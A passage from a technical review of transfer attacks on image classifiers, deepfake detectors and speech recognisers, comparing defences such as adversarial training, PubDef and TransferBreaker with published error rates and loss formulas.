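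Regularisation therefore seems the more likely explanation, but the SAM study never tested the random noise separately from the earlier-layer differences it multiplies. Replacing the noise with fixed weights would show whether randomness matters. Replacing it with the actual changes in other public models derived from SAM would show whether imitating fine-tuning more realistically works better. If the loss works by imitating typical changes, an owner might weaken the attack by fine-tuning in an unusual way, but if it works by disturbing features that many related models share, the owner would have to change those features.

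## Defences and their limits when the models differ

The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains a model to resist attacks built on that same model. A transfer attacker builds attacks on a different model, and in several tests where the two models differed, this training helped less than expected or did harm. An owner who can guess which public model the attacker will use can train against attacks built on that model instead. On fine-tuned speech recognisers, this cut the average word error rate under attack to 27.8%, versus 42.8% with ordinary adversarial training. Most of that advantage disappears if the attacker trains a surrogate with the same defence.

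### What adversarial training covers

In each step of adversarial training, the owner attacks the current version of the model, usually with PGD, and adjusts the weights so that the model answers correctly anyway. With θ for the victim's weights and *L_v* for its loss, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} L_v(x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Adversarial training aims to minimise the maximum loss over every perturbation within the budget, so a model that fully achieved this aim would also resist transfer attacks. In practice, a few rounds of PGD find only some of the harmful perturbations, and only for the training images. An owner who keeps the weights secret therefore gives up some accuracy on unperturbed images partly to resist perturbations that nobody could find without the weights. The model may still be vulnerable to perturbations produced with another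 model.

### Victims that share few classes with the surrogate

Richards and colleagues repeated their overlap experiments on Mini-ImageNet with adversarial training of both the surrogate and the victim. To save computation, they trained with one-step attacks from a random starting point. The adversarially trained victims classified fewer attacked images correctly than ordinary victims did at every combination of shared classes and shared images, although the researchers had expected adversarial training to hamper the attacker. The drop in accuracy was smallest when the two models shared all classes and images, and reached 5.9 percentage points when they shared less. It grew as the number of shared classes fell (correlation −0.55), while the proportion of shared images made almost no difference.

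They attribute this to a kind of overfitting. The target model learns to resist perturbations that arise from its own classes and images, but an attacker's model trained on different classes produces perturbations unlike these.

Richards and colleagues also report that attack success, measured as the drop in accuracy, was lower overall with adversarial training, though by less than they expected. The trained victims therefore ended up 5.9 points lower mainly because they started with lower accuracy, not because the attack did more damage. Perhaps adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy by about the same amount at every overlap, while its protection shrinks as the models share fewer classes and no longer makes up for that loss.

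The experiment changed the attacker's surrogate model as well as the victim model, so a better surrogate could account for part of the result. Masked PGD had made attacks more predictable, but in initial trials, using it during adversarial training made training less stable and the models less accurate.

### Robust models as surrogates

*Defense That Attacks* measures the effect of adversarially training the attacker's model. Its main test uses four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attack perturbs 2,000 ImageNet photographs using a momentum method with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the victims' average accuracy.

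| Surrogate | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarial training helped against ordinary surrogates, where adversarially trained victims kept 15 points more accuracy than undefended ones. When the surrogate was also adversarially trained, they kept only half as much accuracy as the undefended victims. An attacker who can choose between the two surrogates will choose the adversarially trained one, so the defence left its owner worse off in this test. *Defense That Attacks* attributes this to the broader features that adversarially trained models share, such as an ostrich's head and legs.

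An ordinary surrogate still worked better against an ordinary victim from the same architecture family. Attacks from an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5% accuracy, while attacks from an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 reduced it to 12.0%. The ordinary surrogate also did better in the EfficientNet and vision transformer pairs. Adversarially trained surrogates are therefore most useful to an attacker who does not know the victim's architecture.

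The attack budget of 16/255 was eight times the 2/255 used in adversarial training, so this was a harsh test of the defence. Even at 5/255, a white-box attack reduced the eight adversarially trained victims to 6% to 13% accuracy, so they had little resistance at 16/255. A test at 2/255 might favour adversarial training. All the models were trained on ImageNet, so the experiment shows the effect of a different architecture but not of different training data.

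### Deepfake detectors on unfamiliar images

Alecci and colleagues' DUMB scheme, which varies data source, architecture and class balance, originally covered undefended models. *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) extended it to adversarially trained models, and *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) applied it to five detectors of manipulated faces. The deepfake study used FGSM (the one-step gradient sign method), PGD and FPBA, which also alters an image's frequencies, all with a budget of 9/255.

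They trained every detector on FaceForensics++ and attacked images from either that dataset or Celeb-DF. Their "cross-dataset" cases therefore change where the attacked images come from, while the surrogate and victim still have the same training data. In the defended versions, 20% of the training images were adversarial. The table gives success rates averaged over the three attacks.

| Adversarial images in training | FaceForensics++, same architecture | FaceForensics++, other architecture | Celeb-DF, same architecture | Celeb-DF, other architecture |
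|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, one detector | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| FGSM, one detector | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FPBA, one detector | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| FPBA, several detectors | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| All three attacks, one detector | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three attacks, all detectors | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

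On images similar to the training data, every kind of adversarial training helped. Training with all three attacks and all detectors helped most, reducing the success rate of attacks from other architectures from 68.7% to 6.2%. On Celeb-DF, the same training made the detectors slightly more vulnerable than no defence. Only FPBA training reduced the success rate in both Celeb-DF columns, and by no more than 7 percentage points.

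Serrano and colleagues give a more favourable figure for some defences, reporting that PGD training cut attack success by 10.2% on Celeb-DF images with a different architecture. That figure compares the average success rate of three attacks after the training (59.9%) with that of the PGD attack alone before it (66.7%). But the average over all three attacks rose from 55.8% to 59.9%.

The researchers suspect that the detectors overfit to the adversarial patterns in their training set, and other results support this. Training on PGD attacks almost eliminated PGD's success on familiar images, but FGSM, a simpler attack, still succeeded about 31% of the time. Detectors trained on two of the three attacks failed on 30% to 40% of familiar images under the third attack, and on 56% to 73% of Celeb-DF images.

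The Celeb-DF results are harder to interpret because the success rate includes images that a detector misclassified even before the attack. The undefended detectors' average AUC was 0.80 on unaltered Celeb-DF images and 0.95 on FaceForensics++, so many of the errors were probably unrelated to the attack. However, adversarial training slightly raised the AUC on Celeb-DF, so a loss of performance on unaltered images does not explain the reversal.

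The results on familiar images may also overstate how well the defence works. All the attacks came from the five undefended detectors, and the training images appear to have come from the same five. If so, the defended models were trained against the same surrogates that the attacker later used.

### Training against public models

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who can download public models but cannot train one or send many queries. It defends the target model by training it on adversarial examples built in advance on three or four public models. These public models differ mainly in how they were trained, because training method affected the defence more than architecture did.

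Sitawarin and colleagues tested their defence against 11 attacks, each run on 24 public models, and reported its accuracy under the most damaging combination of attack and public model. On ImageNet, the defended model kept 63.0% accuracy, compared with 36.2% for the best ordinary adversarially trained model of the same architecture. Without an attack, its accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 80.4% for an undefended model and 63.0% for the adversarially trained one. It was trained on PGD examples from only three public models, so much of the protection carried over to attacks and surrogates not used in its training.

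The defence also failed against a white-box attack, which reduced the defended model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate and might get past the defence.

### One direction or the whole gradient

This approach suits fine-tuned victims because the owner knows which public model is the most dangerous surrogate. Nafez and colleagues use it in TransferBreaker, their defence for speech recognition. Its first component generates attacks on the frozen base model instead of the victim.

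The one-step formula shows what this changes, with *g_v* again for the victim's gradient and *g_b* for the base model's. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the worst perturbation of the victim, which for a small budget is ε·sign(*g_v*). The loss it minimises is therefore approximately

$$L_v(x,y)+\epsilon\,\lVert g_v\rVert_1$$

To make the second term small, the training has to shrink every entry of the victim's gradient. An attacker who has only the base model would instead use ε·sign(*g_b*). Training on that perturbation minimises approximately

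$$L_v(x,y)+\epsilon\,\langle g_v,\,\mathrm{sign}(g_b)\rangle$$

For each recording, this penalises the victim's response in a single direction and leaves all the others free.

In the earlier example with four input values, the victim's gradient was (4, −2, 1, −1), and a surrogate with signs (+, +, +, −) achieved half the effect of a white-box attack. If that surrogate is the base model and training changes the victim's gradient to (2, −4, 1, −1), the base-model attack has no effect, since 2 − 4 + 1 + 1 = 0. The absolute values of the gradient's entries still add up to 8, so the white-box attack is as strong as before. The owner has stopped the expected attack with little effort, but a surrogate with different signs could still succeed.

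Nafez and colleagues argue that the broader aim constrains a speech model too much, because the model has to choose each piece of a long transcript from a large vocabulary. Doubling the length of ordinary adversarial training for Whisper Medium on Polish lowered its error rate under the base-model attack only from 44.0% to 41.5%. Training on base-model perturbations lowered it to 22.4% in half the time.

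### How TransferBreaker works

The victim starts as a copy of the base model. For each batch of recordings, training then goes through four steps.

1. Choose at random between a base-model perturbation and a mixed one.
2. Build the perturbation with ten rounds of momentum PGD. The base-model version follows only *g_b*. The mixed version begins with 95% of the weight on the base model's gradient and 5% on the victim's, and shifts steadily to equal weights in the last round.
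3. Run the clean and altered recordings through the victim, and the clean recording through the base model.
4. Update the victim's weights to lower the combined loss, leaving the base model unchanged.

With *f_v* for the victim's output, *h_v* and *h_b* for the features from the two encoders and *d* for the number of feature values, the combined loss is

$$L(f_v(x),y)+4\,L(f_v(x+\delta),y)+\frac{2.5}{d}\,\lVert h_v(x+\delta)-h_b(x)\rVert_2^2$$

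The last term pulls the victim's features for the altered recording towards the base model's features for the clean one. Nafez and colleagues added it after noticing that the attack had moved features furthest in the recordings with the most transcription errors. Using the victim's own clean features as the reference also helped, but less. On Polish, Whisper Medium's error rate under attack was 28.4% without a feature term, 26.6% with the victim's own features as the reference and 24.2% with the base model's.

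The mixed perturbations are meant to defend against an attacker who trains a better surrogate. They have to harm both models, so they should resemble the perturbations most likely to transfer between models related to the base model.

### Results on speech

The tests used the same four base models, three languages and faint noise as the attacks on undefended speech models. The table gives average word error rates.

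| Training | Clean speech | Base-model attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

TransferBreaker did better than standard adversarial training on both measures. It added 2.5 points to the error rate on clean speech, but the defended models still had a lower error rate than the public base models, which averaged 24.5%. Training Whisper Medium with TransferBreaker takes 5.2 hours per pass through the data, compared with 2.9 hours for standard adversarial training and 0.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. The finished model runs at its usual speed.

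Cleaning the audio before transcription was much less effective than TransferBreaker. For Whisper Medium in Portuguese, a noise-removal network left the error rate under attack at 62.5%, and a diffusion model designed to reconstruct clean speech left it at 54.4%. The diffusion model also raised the error rate on clean speech to 29.4%. With TransferBreaker, the rates were 21.7% under attack and 15.1% on clean speech.

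Plain PGD with 1,000 rounds beat the main attack, raising that 21.7% to 25.3%, and some attacks designed for transfer also did slightly better. These differences are small compared with the 15-point gap between the two defences. However, every attack used either the victim's own base model or a surrogate fine-tuned from it, so the tests do not show how well a defended model would resist an attack built on an unrelated public model.

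### An attacker who knows the defence

Nafez and colleagues also tested an attacker who has read about TransferBreaker, downloads the base model, applies the whole defence to it using other recordings, and attacks the result. The target models were trained on Common Voice, in which volunteers read short prompts into their own microphones, and the attacker's surrogates were trained on audiobooks in the same language.

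The word error rate rose to between 37.2% and 48.9%, depending on the model and language. The next table shows how much each component of the defence contributed, averaged over three models in Polish and Portuguese.

| Training | Clean speech | Base-model attack | Attack from a defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| Base-model perturbations only | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
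| With the feature term | 15.2% | 21.2% | 56.0% |
| With mixed perturbations | 15.9% | 26.6% | 44.5% |
| Full TransferBreaker | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

Training only on base-model perturbations worked well against the base model but was the weakest defence against the new surrogate, as the four-value example suggests. The mixed perturbations cut the error rate under the adaptive attack by about 12 points but did several points worse against the simpler attack, so an owner who expects only the simpler attack would do better without them.

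Against this attacker, full TransferBreaker led standard adversarial training by only 1.9 points. Nafez and colleagues ran each experiment once and reported no error bars, so that lead could be due to chance. The defended model still did clearly better on clean speech and against an attacker who does not train a surrogate.

### Private data or divergent training

Unlike a white-box attacker, the adaptive attacker has neither the victim's training data nor its exact weights. To separate the effects of lacking each, Nafez and colleagues trained another surrogate on the victim's data, with the same base model, defence and settings. Only the random seed differed. The table shows average results for Whisper Medium and wav2vec 2.0 in Polish and Portuguese, all defended with TransferBreaker.

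| What the attacker uses | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| No attack | 17.0% |
| Public base model | 25.9% |
| Defended surrogate trained on audiobooks | 44.6% |
| Defended surrogate trained on the victim's data | 49.1% |
| The victim itself | 57.8% |

Access to the private data made the attack only 4.5 points stronger. The 8.8 points between the last two rows come from the divergence that a different seed causes. The private data therefore account for about a third of the 13-point gap between the audiobook surrogate and a white-box attack, and divergence accounts for the rest. The largest gain, about 19 points, comes from training a defended surrogate at all, which requires time and public recordings but no secret information.

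The value of the data was almost the same in all four settings, at 4.4 or 4.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in one training run. It may be specific to these recordings, though, since both collections contain people reading aloud in the same language. An owner with hospital dictation or emergency calls might gain more from keeping the data private. In the earlier backbone tests, having the victims' training data gave the attacker no advantage on average, but those victims were undefended.

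Owners benefit automatically when their model's training differs from that of the attacker's model, but an attacker may be able to reduce this protection by using several surrogates at once. Nafez and colleagues tried this with six saved copies from a single training run, which raised the error rate by about 2 points on Polish. Copies from one run share much of their training, so surrogates trained from six different seeds would be a stronger test.
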